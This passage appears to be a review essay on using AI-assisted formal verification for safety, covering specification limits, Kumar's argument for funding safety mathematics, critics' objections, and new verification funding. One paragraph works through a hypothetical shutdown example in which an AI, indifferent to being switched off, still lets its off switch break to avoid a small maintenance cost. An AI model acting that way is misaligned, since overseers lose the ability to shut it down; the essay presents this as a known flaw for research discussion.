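The 123-library project could move quickly because programmers had already spent years writing fuzz tests. Most of what people want from software has no such test. In September Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming agent, described having Claude formalize part of the company's code, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, accept that the bugs were real but write that such a run doesn't show whether the code is correct. They think the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. They have an interest in this view because they work for a verification company, but the sorting example supports them.

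Some requirements are also hard to express. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, discusses TLA+, a popular specification language. Engineers use it to describe a system as a set of possible runs and state what must hold "always" or "eventually" in each run. They can directly state that at most one traffic light is ever green, but not that a password stays hidden from outsiders, because that requirement compares two runs. If the runs differ only in the password, an outsider must see the same thing in both. Engineers can get round this by modelling two copies of the system side by side, but first they have to notice the problem. ARIA's example of a limit on the probability of harm needs a different language, since TLA+ has no probabilities.

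Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but isn't reassured to hear that a system has been "formally verified", because people mean so many different things by it. A tool that showed buyers in plain language what a proof covers and assumes would help, but a company selling verified software has mixed incentives to build one.

### Kumar's case for moving fast

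Yudhister Kumar argued on LessWrong in 2026 that AI's mathematical abilities are ahead of its other abilities, and that this creates an opportunity for safety that almost nobody is ready to use.

The argument starts with Kumar's forecast. He expected that by early 2027 an OpenAI model would handle almost any precisely stated mathematical problem more efficiently than anyone except perhaps the best expert on it. After the autumn of 2026, this looks reasonable.

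Kumar added that AI's ability to do AI research is growing more slowly. Forecasters at AI Futures gave median dates of June 2028 for an AI that automates coding and December 2028 for a superhuman AI researcher. Counting from March 2027, that leaves 15 to 21 months, in which Kumar expects people's ability to verify and understand AI models to improve faster than AI research itself.

Such a period would be most valuable if alignment turns out to be hard, because people will then want guarantees, which are easier to get when proofs take little work to produce. If alignment is easy, today's trial-and-error methods may be enough.

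Kumar then asks who could take advantage of this, and knows of basically nobody building the tools and organisations to turn more than $100 million of computing into mathematics useful for safety. More than money, the field lacks good tools for writing specifications and getting useful proofs out of models, and institutions and people able to spend a large budget well.

The timing is the weakest part of this argument. If AI research speeds up sooner than the forecasters expected, the window could be very short. Funders are also slow. The AI for Math Fund took nine months from opening to announcing its first winners, which is more than half of a 15-month window. So if Kumar is right, a funder should set up organisations and choose questions before the window opens.

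### Are concepts the real bottleneck?

Several readers thought Kumar was trying to fix the wrong shortage. One argued that reducing a scientific or philosophical problem to well-defined mathematics is usually most of the work of solving it, and that nobody knows how to do this systematically. This reader thought there are basically no well-defined mathematical problems today whose solutions would help much with the dangers of very capable AI. Another wrote that alignment needs better conceptual insight more than guarantees.

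At $2,000 each, $100 million would pay for 50,000 attempts at hard problems, but safety researchers don't have a list of 50,000 problems worth attempting.

Kumar largely agrees that concepts are important but thinks that proofs that are easy to get help people find them, because researchers can test the consequences of a definition much faster. Game theorists could compute equilibria in far more situations, and moral philosophers could quickly see what their theories imply. On Kumar's scale of problems, software is at the easy end, since programmers have a tradition of writing specifications, and formalizing properties of minds is at the hard end. Questions such as how to break a neural network into understandable circuits are in between, and trying out definitions could help with those soon.

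A small example shows what both sides have in mind. Suppose a researcher wants an AI that doesn't resist being switched off. The AI expects value $V$ if it keeps running, and the researcher proposes to credit it with the same value $V$ if someone presses the off switch. If the probability of a press is $p$, the AI expects

$$pV + (1-p)V = V,$$

whatever $p$ is, so it gains nothing by preventing the press. But suppose the switch needs maintenance that costs the AI a small amount $\varepsilon$. It expects $V - \varepsilon$ if it maintains the switch and $V$ if it lets the switch break, so it lets the switch break. Safety theorists found this flaw by hand years ago. A good prover could have derived it in minutes, which supports Kumar. It couldn't have told the researcher that a broken switch is bad, or what definition to try next, which supports the critics.

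A different objection was that theory can make AI more capable as well as safer. A full mathematical account of how neural networks learn might lead to faster training methods, and a theory of which operations a model can't perform might help someone build one that can perform them. The answer in the discussion was that theory has contributed very little to deep learning in twenty years. Developers can make AI more capable by trying many things and keeping what works, while safety needs methods that work every time, so safety should gain more from theory. The critic replied that much of this theory is just not useful for capabilities *yet*.

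Theory's poor record dates from a time when proofs took experts months. If proofs become easy to produce for safety researchers, they will for AI developers too, so the past twenty years may be a poor guide. Funders can reduce the risk of speeding up AI development by choosing questions about limits on behaviour over questions about how to train networks faster, though some research will bear on both.

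### New money for the gaps

Some organisations are starting to fill these gaps. Kumar reports that Convergent Research, a nonprofit that sets up research organisations, is preparing one devoted to producing specifications. It would be a "focused research organisation", like the nonprofit that develops Lean.

Kumar also cites an AI model's estimate that Convergent's project, Theorem, Fulcrum and ARIA's programme had attracted $105–145 million in total. ARIA's programme accounted for $79 million, leaving at most $66 million for the other three. Coefficient Giving's 2026 funding for Resolution, at $160 million, is larger than the whole estimate and is meant partly for AI-assisted theory of alignment. Resolution therefore comes close to the organisation that Kumar said nobody was building, but it will have to show that it can find enough good questions.

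The other is $70 million for a new company, &Truth, from unnamed investors it describes as leaders in AI safety and venture capital. According to Kim (2026), in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*, the company is building tools that check code against formal requirements and produce proofs that others can inspect, and it plans to release its basic libraries as open source. If some of the investors are safety funders, they have chosen to invest in verification instead of making grants for it. An investment can grow much larger than a grant, but the company will need paying customers, so it may do little for a small water company.

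Nonprofits can verify software that many people use but few pay for. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, mentions one such effort, Signal Shot, which aims to verify the messaging app Signal end to end. The project has a page on the Beneficial AI Foundation's website.

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as the lower-risk target for donors, provided there is a concrete plan for getting people to adopt the verified version. It also recommends tools that fit into programmers' normal work, and more benchmarks for writing specifications and proofs. The benchmarks are a harder choice for funders worried about spillover, because AI companies could use them to improve their models. A safety funder has a better reason to pay for specification benchmarks than for proof benchmarks, because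 AI companies already do well at proofs, while models are weaker at writing specifications and people who can write them are scarce.
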